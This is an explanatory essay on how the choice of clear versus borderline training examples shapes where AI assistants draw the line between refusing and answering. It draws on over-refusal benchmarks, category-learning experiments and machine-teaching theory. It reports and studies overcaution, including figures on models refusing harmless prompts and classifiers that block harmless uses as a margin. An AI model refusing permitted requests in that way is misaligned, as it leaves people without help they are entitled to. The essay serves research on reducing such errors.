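# Prototypical and Borderline Examples in Teaching AI Systems Where to Refuse

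## Prototypical examples, borderline examples and the refusal boundary

Developers of AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude want their systems to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud, and answer the rest. Each assistant uses a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers teach the model to decline largely by example. They collect requests, pair each with the response they want, and train the model on these pairs. The collection covers only a small fraction of what people later ask, so the model's behaviour on other requests depends on how it generalises from the examples the developers chose.

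Under a given policy, the *refusal boundary* is the line between the requests a system should refuse and those it should answer. *Over-refusal* means refusing a request that the system should answer, and a *missed refusal* means answering one that it should refuse.

### Five requests about an election

The election rules of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, give a concrete boundary. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says they forbid deceptive campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence political discourse, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about how to vote. People may still ask for campaign material, which Anthropic counts as legitimate in its own tests. Here are five invented requests under those rules.

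| Request | Right response | Distance from the boundary | Alarming words | Do informed judges agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When do the polls open on Tuesday?" | Answer | Far | None | Yes |
| "How should our campaign attack the mayor's record?" | Answer | Far | "attack" | Yes |
| "Write a spoof concession speech by the governor for a comedy site to post on the eve of the vote." | Disputed | Unclear | None | No |
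| "The election is on Tuesday. Write a friendly reminder telling people on the north side that they vote on Wednesday." | Refuse | Close | None | Yes |
| "Help me forge 500 absentee ballots." | Refuse | Far | "forge" | Yes |

The question about polling hours and the request for forged ballots are *prototypical examples*, which are typical members of their categories and far from the boundary. The question about the mayor is a *risky-looking harmless request*, which a system should answer even though its wording resembles that of harmful requests. It uses the violent word "attack", but criticising an incumbent is ordinary campaigning. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of refusal training, builds test cases in the same way, including "attack" in electoral campaign analysis and "targeted killing" in a paper on international relations.

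The false reminder contains no alarming words, but it misleads people about when to vote. It is a *borderline example*, meaning a case close to the refusal boundary that still has a settled right answer. Changing "Wednesday" to "Tuesday" would make it a public service. The two versions form a *boundary pair*, meaning two similarly worded requests on the same topic, one that the system should refuse and one that it should answer.

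The spoof speech is a *contested case*, a request on which informed judges disagree about the right answer. A spoof published the night before a vote could be seen as legitimate satire or as an illegitimate attempt to sway voters with fake content. Reading the request more carefully will not settle that disagreement, whereas a moment's attention is enough to settle the reminder case.

A request can sound alarming without being close to the refusal boundary, or the reverse, and neither property implies that people disagree about it. Researchers nevertheless use "borderline" for all three. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for harmless prompts that a model has rewritten from harmful ones so that they still look suspicious. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a middle tier of biological risk. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses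 prompts that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly safe, which it calls controversial. A finding that "borderline examples help" could therefore be about any of the three.

An example's distance from the refusal boundary also depends on the policy. Each boundary pair in *Safety for Whom?* contains a request for a factual explanation and a request for advocacy about the same named event or institution. The study labels the advocacy request harmful. Under Anthropic's rules, a request for campaign content is legitimate, so both requests in many of these pairs would fall on the same side of the boundary.

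A trained model also has its own boundary, where it switches from answering to refusing. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for this boundary in several models by recording each model's internal state at the last token (word fragment) of a prompt and projecting these states onto two dimensions. Harmless and harmful prompts formed separate clusters, and the harmless prompts that models tend to refuse often lay near the border between them. Both kinds of error occur where the model's boundary differs from the policy's. The question about attacking the mayor's record is far from the policy's boundary, but a model that has learned to react to the word "attack" may still refuse it.

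### How examples reach a model

*Safety fine-tuning* trains a language model further on requests paired with the desired refusals or answers. This adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the desired responses more likely, and the change persists in every later conversation. *Few-shot prompting* places a few labelled examples in the model's input before the request. It doesn't change the weights, so its effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the input.

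Text in the input can still move a model's refusal boundary a long way. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested Meta's Llama 2 with and without its original system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes each conversation and in this case stressed safety. With the same weights, the model fully refused 38% of a set of harmless requests when it had the prompt and 14% when it didn't. Worked examples in the input have a similar effect. When Cui and colleagues compared several defences against misuse on two models, the defence that relied on demonstrations in the input produced the most refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

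Later sections cover two other uses of examples. Some developers use them to train a *guard classifier*, a separate model that checks whether a request or response breaks a policy. In *active learning*, the learner, or an algorithm acting for it, chooses which examples people should label.

### Measuring the two errors

Measuring refusals requires two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. *RISA* (2026), a method for correcting refusals, gives the usual definitions: the correct refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless but sensitive prompts that it refuses. If every response is either a refusal or an answer, the missed-refusal rate is 100% minus the correct refusal rate.

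Refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts mean little unless they are read together. XSTest, the test set that Röttger and colleagues built, has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. A program that refuses everything gets all the harmful prompts right and all the harmless ones wrong. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model refused 76.0% of the harmful prompts and 9.2% of the harmless ones just after safety fine-tuning with a fixed refusal text.

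| System | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Correct out of 450 | Difference between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 200 (100%) | 250 (100%) | 200 (44.4%) | 0 points |
| Answers everything | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 250 (55.6%) | 0 points |
| Fine-tuned model | 152 (76.0%) | 23 (9.2%) | 379 (84.2%) | 66.8 points |

The useless program scores 24 points higher than the fine-tuned model when only harmful prompts are counted. The last column gives the correct refusal rate minus the over-refusal rate, known in statistics as Youden's J, and this measure identifies both degenerate systems.

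The rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues sorted responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where the model first objects to a question and then addresses it. They found that Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partially refused 21.6%. A script that searched the same responses for phrases like "I'm sorry" counted 48.4% as refusals, while GPT-4 as judge classified 30.4% as full refusals and 5.6% as partial. The script also counted GPT-4's advice on a dead hamster as a refusal, because the advice opened with condolences.

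The opposite error also occurs. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Anthropic's models often responded to harmful prompts by pointing the user to support resources, and the automatic judge scored these responses as engagement even though they did not comply. Some researchers have added intermediate grades. Zhang and colleagues count "safe partial compliance" as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts, and *RISA* credits a response to a harmless prompt only if it is both safe and responsive.

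Requests labeled harmful need checking too. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) sorted 390 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that models are supposed to refuse, and kept 296 as clearly harmful. Of the others, 29 were dual-use, 33 broke a policy without being clearly harmful, and 32 were not harmful at all. A model that handled all 390 sensibly would answer those 32 and so show a missed-refusal rate of 8%.

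### Over-refusal benchmarks

XSTest was the first test set devoted to over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 harmless prompts for each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), another places violent words in a safe setting such as a video game, and others ask for definitions or historical facts. They then edited the prompts as little as possible to make them clearly harmful, for example by changing "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) to "kill a person". In the 2023 results, Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 99.5% of the harmful prompts but also 38% of the harmless ones. An unmoderated Mistral model fully refused only 23.5% of the harmful prompts and under 1% of the harmless ones. GPT-4 fully refused 97.5% of the harmful prompts and 6.4% of the harmless ones.

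XSTest's prompts resemble boundary pairs in their wording, but a person could easily judge both halves, since the harmless ones are designed to be clearly safe. XSTest measures sensitivity to alarming words, so a good score does not show how a model would handle the false election reminder. Röttger and colleagues make the more general point that failing a type of prompt demonstrates a specific weakness, while passing does not establish a strength.

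By 2024 models such as Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless prompts, and Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench by generating prompts automatically instead of writing them by hand. A lightly safeguarded model generated 2,000 harmful "seed" prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each into five prompts that should look suspicious but be harmless. Three other models voted on the results, and the 80,000 that a majority judged safe went into the benchmark. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts is used to detect models that answer everything. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote may still be harmful, so a flawless model would refuse those and record a small over-refusal rate on the full set.

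OR-Bench also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, chosen because at least three of the largest or newest models had refused them. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset. These rates don't estimate how often an ordinary user would have been refused, because every prompt in both sets was written to provoke a refusal.

Later benchmarks select prompts even more aggressively. For FalseReject, one model proposes suspicious-looking prompts, a second challenges them, and the pipeline keeps only those that at least one model in a pool refuses. Human annotators then checked a test set of 1,100. Zhang and colleagues ran the same models on several benchmarks and found average refusal rates of 6.2% on OR-Bench, 12.1% on XSTest and 40.5% on FalseReject. The OR-Bench rate may be low because, as Pan and colleagues report, much of the full set sits among plainly harmless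 prompts in the models' internal representations. For MORBench, their own benchmark of 8,400 prompts in seven languages, they picked candidates by position relative to each model's refusal boundary.

Small differences in wording also have a large effect on refusal. The prompt-writing instructions in *The Safety Operator* (2026) exclude openly protective phrasing ("Explain security measures to prevent...") because models almost never refuse it. Over-refusal reached 18% to 20% with ambiguous or narrative phrasing.

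Models with similar average refusal rates can also differ in how consistently they refuse. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, generated five paraphrases for each of 2,000 prompts from earlier benchmarks and compared each refused wording with the most similar wordings that the model accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B had almost the same refusal rate, 4.65% and 4.66%, but the measure flagged 41% of Mistral's refusals as seriously inconsistent with its acceptance of similar wordings, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

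### Results for recent models

Some models now make almost no errors on their developer's own election tests. In April 2026, Anthropic paired 300 harmful election requests with 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. These results do not carry over to other topics. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in matched triples. Each triple kept the task the same and varied the risk of the target protein. Refusal rates on these identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. Grok 4.20 separated the risk tiers best, with a Youden's J of 0.787, though it ranked seventh by how much it refused. Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests. However, the tiers follow lists of dangerous organisms, and a protein that binds a toxin can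 also neutralise it, so the right response to the riskiest tier is open to dispute.

Models that refuse more harmful prompts still tend to refuse more harmless ones. In 2024, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates across 32 models. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which uses newly generated prompts, finds 0.836. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on its safety tests but answered only 78–84% of its harmless boundary questions. Sensitive historical and political topics were among the most over-refused, at 13.3% on average, compared with 3.3% for illegal activities. XSTest scores had a weak negative correlation with SSP-Bench's over-refusal results, which is another reason not to treat over-refusal benchmarks as interchangeable.

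Anthropic's 2026 reports show models moving in both directions on the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones. On coding requests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Opus 5 is a partial exception to the trade-off, since Anthropic reports both high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

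Some refusals come from a guard classifier and reveal little about what the model learned from its examples. Fable 5.1's classifiers are designed to block certain harmless uses as a safety margin. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI measured refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions for the earlier Fable 5.

### Posing the question

Anyone assembling examples can include only a limited number and has to choose which ones. The question here is how far from the refusal boundary those examples should lie to keep both over-refusal and missed refusals low on requests the model has never seen. The policy, the number of examples, and the split between refusals and answers are held fixed, and every label is assumed to be correct.

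Each of these conditions rules out a different explanation for a good or bad result. If a developer adds 500 borderline examples to an existing set, any improvement might come from the larger number of examples. If borderline examples make the results worse, the cause might be incorrect labels. If the close cases also contain more violent words than the clear ones, the experiment varies wording as well as distance from the boundary. The new requests should include both clear and close cases, because a gain near the boundary could come with a loss far from it. The experiment should also compare mixtures, such as 80 clear cases and 20 close ones, with 100 of either kind.

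## Experiments on how people learn categories from examples

Psychologists have run this comparison on people, usually with simpler material than requests to a chatbot. In a typical experiment, participants learn an invented distinction, such as which lines on a screen count as "long". They see one line at a time, guess its category, and find out whether they were right. They then classify new lines without feedback. Because the experimenter sets the category boundary, they can place the training lines near it or far from it while keeping the number of lines the same and the labels correct.

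In several of these experiments, people learned better from clear examples than from borderline ones. The usual explanation is that human memory is limited, so this result may not apply to a language model.

### Summaries and stored examples

In the *prototype account*, people who have seen several members of a category remember a summary of its average or characteristic features, and they put a new item in the category whose summary it most resembles. In the *exemplar account*, they remember the individual examples and compare the new item with all of them. *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?* traces the prototype account to Posner and Keele (1968) and Rosch and Mervis (1975), and the exemplar account to Medin and Schaffer (1978) and Nosofsky (1986).

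Both accounts can explain why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. A robin is close to the average bird and also resembles many individual birds. The accounts differ on unusual cases. Seeing one penguin barely changes a learner's average bird, but a learner who remembers that penguin can use it to recognise the next one.

A learner might do better to build a prototype from the examples it meets than to store every example, which takes more memory. Apostel, Hahn and Rose (2023), in *Jackdaws form categorical prototypes based on experience with category exemplars*, tested this with two jackdaws that sorted patterns of coloured spheres. Some sessions began with the two prototypes and gradually added less similar patterns. Others mixed all degrees of similarity from the start, without identifying the prototypes. The birds seemed to rely mainly on a general representation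 of each category, even in the mixed sessions.

Which examples people consider typical also depends on the alternatives. In *Memory for Category Information Is Idealized Through Contrast With Competing Options*, changing the response options distorted participants' idea of a category. The proposed mechanism, contrast with the competing options, would explain why people sometimes judge average members the most typical and sometimes extreme ones. A developer who writes "typical" harmful requests with harmless ones in mind may therefore write requests that are more extreme than the ones users send.

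### The exemplar model in numbers

Nosofsky's version of the exemplar account, the Generalized Context Model, gives exact predictions. It uses a regularity that the psychologist Roger Shepard found across species and kinds of stimulus. As Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026), in *Is Generalization General?*, describe it, the tendency to treat a new item like a familiar one falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them:

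similarity = exp(−c × distance)

The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls. In the simplest form of the model, the probability of choosing a category is its share of the total similarity:

P(long) = similarity to all long examples ÷ similarity to all examples

Suppose line lengths run from 0 to 10, the boundary is at 5 and c is 0.5. A learner has stored one short line of length 1 and one long line of length 9, and now sees a line of length 7. Its distance from the short example is 6, which gives a similarity of exp(−3), or 0.050. Its distance from the long example is 2, which gives exp(−1), or 0.368. The learner answers "long" with probability 0.368 ÷ (0.050 + 0.368), or 88%.

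If the two stored lines are instead close to the boundary, at 4.5 and 5.5, the distances become 2.5 and 1.5, the similarities become 0.287 and 0.472, and the probability of the right answer drops to 62%. The odds depend only on the difference between the two distances, which was 4 in the first case and is 1 in the second. For any new line longer than 5.5, that difference stays at 1, the gap between the stored lines, so examples this close to the boundary leave the learner unsure even about very long lines.

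The number of examples matters too. If the learner stores ten short lines at 1 and still only one long line at 9, the point where "long" and "short" are equally likely moves from 5 to 7.3, so lines between those lengths now count as short. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Hendrickson and colleagues in which participants saw either 4 or 12 examples of a target category. When participants were also learning a second category, seeing 12 examples made them extend the target category further, as in the line example. When they were learning the target category alone, seeing 12 made them extend it less far, which the exemplar model does not predict.

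The full model has two more constants:

P(long) = (b + L)^γ ÷ [(b + L)^γ + (b + S)^γ]

L and S are the summed similarities to the long and short examples. The constant b stands for irrelevant memories that come to mind whatever the item is. The exponent γ (gamma) controls how consistently the learner picks the category with the higher total. With γ at 10 and b at 0, the learner with examples at 4.5 and 5.5 classifies the line of length 7 correctly more than 99% of the time, compared with 62% when γ is 1.

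A related model by Nosofsky and Palmeri gives γ a psychological meaning. In the model, a person recalls stored examples one at a time, with similar ones more likely to come up, and answers once recollections from one category outnumber those from the other by enough. γ corresponds to the required lead. When γ is low, a few unlucky recollections can decide the answer.

### Training on cleaned-up examples

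If people decide by recalling a few cases, a teacher can help by making misleading cases rarer in their memory. Suppose 70% of the relevant cases someone remembers point to the right answer. A person who recalls three at random and follows the majority will be wrong 21.6% of the time, compared with about 2% for a person who recalls 25. If the teacher raises the share to 95%, even the person who recalls three will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

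In what psychologists call *idealised training*, the teacher makes ambiguous cases less prominent by moving items away from the boundary, reducing the variation within each category, or giving every item the label that is usually right for its kind. Giguère and Love (2011) report three studies in *Determinants of learning difficulty and boundary uncertainty in unidimensional category learning*. Two used perceptual categories and varied the spread of the items and the type of feedback. In the third, participants predicted the outcomes of real baseball games after training on either actual or idealised results. The idealised groups did better in all three, even though the tests used unidealised items. In a 2013 paper, Giguère and Love attributed the benefit to limited, noisy retrieval from memory.

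Hornsby and Love (2014) also found this benefit with medical images, in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*. They taught two groups of people to classify mammograms as normal or tumorous. One group trained only on images that people in a preliminary study had found relatively unambiguous, and the other trained on a representative range. The first group was more accurate on a test that covered the range, but it had trouble with images very unlike those it had trained on. That is a serious drawback for anyone choosing refusal examples, since users will send many requests unlike any in the training set.

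These experiments don't isolate the effect of distance from the boundary. The stronger baseball team can lose, so an idealised set of results may also contain fewer misleading labels. Any benefit from removing misleading labels is not evidence against including correctly labelled borderline examples.

### Near and far examples with correct labels

Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, came closer to isolating distance. They fitted the full exemplar model to data from one of Giguère and Love's experiments, which gave a γ of about 4.8, and made a second version with γ ten times higher to represent a learner with almost unlimited capacity. For each version, they searched for the 20 training lines that would produce the fewest errors on 60 test lines spaced evenly along a scale from 0 to 1. Lines above 0.5 usually belonged to one category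 and lines below it to the other, but the categories overlapped, so even the best possible classifier would be wrong 21.6% of the time.

| Training set | Where the 20 lines lie | Predicted error, limited learner | Predicted error, near-unlimited learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clump-Far | Two tight groups far from the boundary, near 0.13 and 0.87 | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread | Evenly spaced outwards on both sides | 26.1% | 21.6% |
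| Clump-Near | Two tight groups just either side of the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | Anywhere, with labels that are sometimes misleading | 33.2% on average | 26.2% on average |

Patil and colleagues then randomly assigned 600 people recruited online to the four sets. Each participant saw 20 lines with feedback and then classified the 60 test lines without feedback. During training, the Clump-Far group gave the best possible answer 89.9% of the time and the Random group 65.2%. On the test, the Clump-Far and Spread groups did significantly better than the other two and did not differ significantly from each other. The Clump-Near group did worst, significantly worse than the Random group. 97% of participants could tell which of the two lines closest to the boundary was longer, so poor eyesight doesn't explain this result.

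The Clump-Far and Clump-Near sets have the same number of examples and the same split between categories, and every label in both is correct. These learners did better with clear examples than with borderline ones. The Spread result is just as relevant to a developer, because that set mixed borderline and clear examples, and people learned from it about as well as from clear examples alone.

The fitted constants also show where close examples reduce accuracy. The next table applies the formula to a limited learner with ten examples per category, all at the positions shown.

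| New line (boundary at 0.50) | Correct after training at 0.13 and 0.87 | Correct after training at 0.435 and 0.565 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 64% | 71% |
| 0.70 | 91% | 72% |
| 0.90 | 98% | 67% |

Close examples help with new lines within about 0.1 of the boundary and hurt with all the others. Only a fifth of the test lines were in that zone, so clear examples did better overall. Under the same model, close examples would do better if all the test lines were close to the boundary. With the higher value of γ, every percentage in the table rises above 99%.

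Very extreme examples aren't ideal either. Moving the clear examples to the ends of the scale, at 0 and 1, would lower accuracy at 0.70 from 91% to 86% and raise it at 0.95 by only about one point. This happens because, when the examples are far from a new line, their similarity to it is small compared with the constant b, which represents the background of irrelevant memories.

In the reviews published by NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer disputed the conclusion about idealisation. The idealised sets had beaten one non-idealised set, the random one, and the reviewer did not think this showed that idealisation was the best strategy for people with limited capacity. The reviewer also pointed out that the search allowed only labels that matched the correct side of the boundary, so part of the idealisation was assumed. Patil and colleagues replied that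 they had wanted to see which examples the search would select, and had not set out to show that idealised sets beat random ones. They said the search had placed the examples far from the boundary without being told to.

The objection is right about labels. A fairer test would have included a set spread along the scale like the Spread set but with some misleading labels. The objection is weaker against the finding about distance, because that finding is based on two sets with equally correct labels. A second reviewer noted that the best set did only modestly better than the random one and that the experiment tried only one arrangement of categories.

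### Starting with easy or hard cases

Animal experiments going back to Lawrence (1952) suggest that a teacher who uses both prototypical and borderline examples should start with easy ones. Animals that first learned to tell a black square from a white one later distinguished two similar greys better than animals that had trained on the greys throughout. Psychologists call this *transfer along a continuum*, and have since found it in people learning to distinguish faces, birdsong and mammograms.

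The standard explanation for why starting with easy cases helps is that they direct attention to the feature that matters. Mackintosh and Little (1970) found evidence for this in pigeons. Starting with easy cases still helped when the experimenters reversed the correct responses between the easy and hard stages, so the birds must have learned something more general than which response to give. However, most of these experiments compare an easy start with hard training throughout. They support beginning with clear cases, but don't show that a teacher should leave out the difficult ones.

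Human teachers seem to have a similar intuition. People whom Avrahami and colleagues (1997) asked to teach a category by example tended to start with clear cases and move on to borderline ones. In *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, Roads and colleagues (2018) collected 237 images of melanomas and benign skin lesions to test this order. They sorted the images into easy, medium and hard groups, each with equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions, and found an advantage for training that moved from easy images to hard ones.

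Spiering and Ashby (2008), in *Initial training with difficult items facilitates information integration, but not rule-based category learning*, compared training in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order. All three orders worked equally well when people could state the rule in words, but when the rule was hard to put into words, people who started with the hardest items did much better than the rest.

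The second kind of category used striped patterns that varied in stripe width and angle. The boundary ran diagonally, so classifying every pattern correctly required both features. Someone who looked at only one feature could classify all of the easy patterns correctly, but only 80% of the moderate ones and 60% of the hard ones. Spiering and Ashby argued that training on easy patterns let people keep this inadequate one-feature rule, while training on hard patterns made them give it up.

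In the original study, people who started with hard items were ahead by about 14 percentage points in the second block of trials and 15 points in the final one. *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning* (Edmunds, Wills and Milton, 2017) reports four experiments with the same category structure, in which this advantage largely failed to replicate.

| Experiment | People analysed | Items compared | Lead of the easy-first group | Bayes factor |
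|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | Moderate | 3.5 points | 0.07 |
| 2 | 43 | Moderate | 2.5 points | 0.05 |
| 3 | 38 | All | 1.3 points | 0.05 |
| 4, second block | 52 | Moderate | 0.9 points | 0.09 |
| 4, final block | 52 | All | −4.9 points | 0.71 |

A Bayes factor below one third counts as evidence that the original effect is absent, and one above three as evidence that it is present. The first four results therefore count against an advantage for starting with hard items, but they don't show an advantage for starting with easy ones. The final-block result is inconclusive. Edmunds and colleagues add that the hard-to-easy group took that last test right after a block of easy items, so recent practice on them could explain its lead.

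The failed replication casts doubt on the claim about order, but the diagonal categories still illustrate a problem with easy examples. A person can answer every easy item correctly with the wrong rule, and more easy items won't expose the mistake. However, people don't seem to drop the rule any sooner if they see the hard items first.

### Near misses

Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at MIT, built a program around this problem in 1970. It learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. An arch has two upright blocks with a third resting on top. Winston also gave the program *near misses*, which are non-examples that differ from the concept in one important respect. In one near miss the uprights touched, so the program learned that an arch must have a gap between them. In another the third block lay on the ground, so it learned that the uprights must support that block.

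A near miss works because it differs from an arch only in the feature that matters. A pile of bricks also isn't an arch, but it differs from one in so many ways that the program could not have identified which difference mattered. An arch and its near miss are equivalent to a boundary pair, like the two election reminders that differ only in the day of the vote.

Unlike Patil and colleagues' participants, Winston's program stored every condition it learned exactly and always received correct labels. It also learned explicit conditions rather than relying on overall similarity. Lee and colleagues describe how experimenters can tell these two ways of learning apart in people. After learning that one shade of grey belongs to a category and a slightly lighter shade doesn't, some people respond most strongly to the shade they trained on and less to darker ones, which suggests they are relying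 on similarity. Others respond just as strongly, or more strongly, as the shades get darker, as if they had learned "the darker one belongs". Both patterns can appear in a single experiment.

Someone who has learned "the darker one belongs" from two similar greys can classify black and white correctly. In the exemplar model, though, similar examples leave the learner unsure about clear cases. The harm in the Clump-Near condition therefore depends on people judging new lines by their similarity to a few remembered ones.

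The best examples and the best order also depend on the structure of the category. For overlapping categories that differ along a single dimension, the evidence favours clear cases, or a spread that includes them. Starting with easy examples helps when the relevant feature is hard to notice, as with Lawrence's greys. Spiering and Ashby found no difference between orders for categories with an easily stated rule. When the rule is difficult to state, the evidence for starting with hard items is now weak. Teaching a category that depends on several conditions at once requires near misses, at any point in the sequence, because clear cases cannot show which conditions are essential.

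### Which premises apply to language models

The premise of limited memory applies least well. Safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the model doesn't recall a few training examples at random each time a request arrives. Patil and colleagues treat most machine learning systems as having unlimited capacity, and their near-unlimited learner made the same number of errors with Clump-Far, Spread and Clump-Near. For such a learner, the experiment gives no reason to avoid or prefer borderline examples. This removes an argument for clear examples, but it doesn't predict what fine-tuning will do, because a fine-tuned language model isn't simply an exemplar model with a high γ.

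Language models can still be inconsistent because developers usually have them choose each word partly at random. A model may refuse a request near its own boundary on one attempt and answer it on the next. Clearer training examples reduce misleading recollections in people, but they would not reduce this randomness in the same way, because it enters when the model produces its response. Few-shot prompting is closer to the human experiments because the model has only a few examples and can still use them when it responds, although it may also treat them as typical of what it will see.

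Misleading labels are a problem for both kinds of learner. In the model of Patil and colleagues, random training sets raised the near-unlimited learner's error from 21.6% to 26.2%. The reviewer who questioned their conclusion also suspected that idealised examples would help machine classifiers when the training set is small. Twenty lines is a very small set, but developers often have thousands of examples, and a few wrong labels among them should do less damage unless they are concentrated near the boundary.

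The participants also started without any concept of the category, since nobody knew before the experiment where a "long" line began. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about fraud, violence and medicine when safety fine-tuning starts, and the separate clusters that Pan and colleagues found for harmful and harmless prompts suggest that trained models distinguish the clear cases well. A clear example may therefore teach such a model less than it would teach a person new to the task. The model still has to be taught where a particular developer's policy draws the line, for instance between persuasion and deception in campaign material.

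Requests also differ from one another in far more ways than lines do, and the human research points to a risk here that doesn't depend on memory. If every harmful example resembles "Help me forge 500 absentee ballots" and every harmless one resembles "When do the polls open on Tuesday?", a model could classify the whole training set correctly by reacting to words like "forge". A model using that rule would refuse the question about attacking the mayor's record and allow the friendly reminder with the wrong date.

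## What learning theory and active learning say about the choice

Patil and colleagues modelled a learner with near-unlimited capacity and found that it did equally well whether its training examples were near the category boundary or far from it. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how learners generalise from examples, suggests that this result depended on the examples lying symmetrically on either side of the boundary, as they did in every training set except the random one. A developer can't arrange refusal examples that way without knowing exactly where the boundary is.

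### Locating a point on a line

Suppose every request has a position between 0 and 1, with the most harmful requests at 0, and the policy is to refuse everything below 0.3. A learner knows that there is a boundary but not where it is, and must narrow its location to an interval no wider than 0.01.

If the developer labels n requests at random, the nearest labelled request on each side of the boundary will be about 1/n away on average. The interval between the two is then about 2/n wide, so the task takes about 200 labels. All but the two closest to the boundary turn out to be redundant.

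A learner that picks its own questions can halve the interval containing the boundary with each label. It asks about 0.5 and learns that the request is harmless, asks about 0.25 and learns that it is harmful, then asks about 0.375. After seven labels the interval is 1/128, or about 0.008, wide. A teacher who already knows the boundary needs only two examples, such as a harmful request at 0.295 and a harmless one at 0.305.

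*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses this problem to introduce *machine teaching*, the study of how a teacher who already knows the right answer can choose the best training set for a learner. The teacher's advantage grows with the precision required. Narrowing the boundary's location to an interval of 0.001 takes about 2,000 random labels, or ten labels chosen by repeatedly halving the interval, but the teacher still needs only two examples.

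A developer has part of the teacher's knowledge. Someone who wrote an election policy can usually tell whether a given request violates it, but can't list from memory the requests that fall just inside or outside it, so they have to search for them.

The *teaching dimension* of a rule is the smallest number of examples from which a given learner arrives at exactly that rule:

TD(rule, learner) = smallest |D| such that learner(D) = {rule}

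The teaching dimension is the smallest number of labelled examples that will teach a learner a given rule. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate it with the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and a cut-off somewhere among them. Two neighbouring numbers with opposite labels identify the cut-off, and one number is enough if all ten fall on the same side. On a continuous line, infinitely many cut-offs fit between any two examples, so a learner that keeps every rule consistent with its examples can never narrow them down to one, and the teaching dimension is infinite. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that puts the boundary midway between the closest opposing examples, needs only two.

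Those two examples need not be close together. For this learner, examples at 0.1 and 0.5 locate a boundary at 0.3 as exactly as examples at 0.29 and 0.31 do. Close examples limit the error when the teacher doesn't know the midpoint or how the learner chooses among rules that fit. If the examples are 0.02 apart, any learner that classifies both correctly has located the boundary to within 0.02.

The safeguard is useful to a developer who trains several models on the same refusal data. In *No Learner Left Behind*, Zhu, Liu and Lopes prove that adding different learners to a group never reduces the number of examples needed to teach all of them with one training set. They also show, for two kinds of statistical learner, that this number rises as the learners become more different.

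### When clear examples put the boundary in the wrong place

Now suppose that requests are spread evenly along the line, with harmful ones from 0 to 0.3 and harmless ones from 0.3 to 1. A learner that follows the prototype account stores the average of each group, 0.15 for harmful requests and 0.65 for harmless ones, and places its boundary halfway between them, at 0.40. It refuses every harmful request, but it also refuses the harmless ones between 0.3 and 0.4, a seventh of all harmless requests. Even a million more examples from the same line would not correct this, because the two averages would stay the same.

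The error arises because harmless requests cover more of the line, so their average is further from the boundary than the harmful average is. Assistants face a similar imbalance, since people ask about far more harmless subjects than harmful ones. A learner that corrects its mistakes, as a language model does during fine-tuning, would move its boundary back after misclassifying a harmless example at 0.35. But if the developer supplies only requests near 0.15 and 0.65, a learner with its boundary at 0.40 classifies them all correctly and has nothing to correct.

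### When close examples do

Requests vary in more than one way, which makes a single close pair much less informative. If we add a second feature unrelated to harm, such as length, which also runs from 0 to 1, the true boundary becomes a vertical line at 0.3. A pair with one example on each side shows that the boundary passes between them, but not the boundary's direction. A support vector machine draws its line at right angles to the segment joining the two examples, so an accidental difference in length tilts the line.

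| Harmful example (harm, length) | Harmless example (harm, length) | Share of all requests misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29, 0.50 | 0.31, 0.52 | 23% |
| 0.05, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.52 | 1% |

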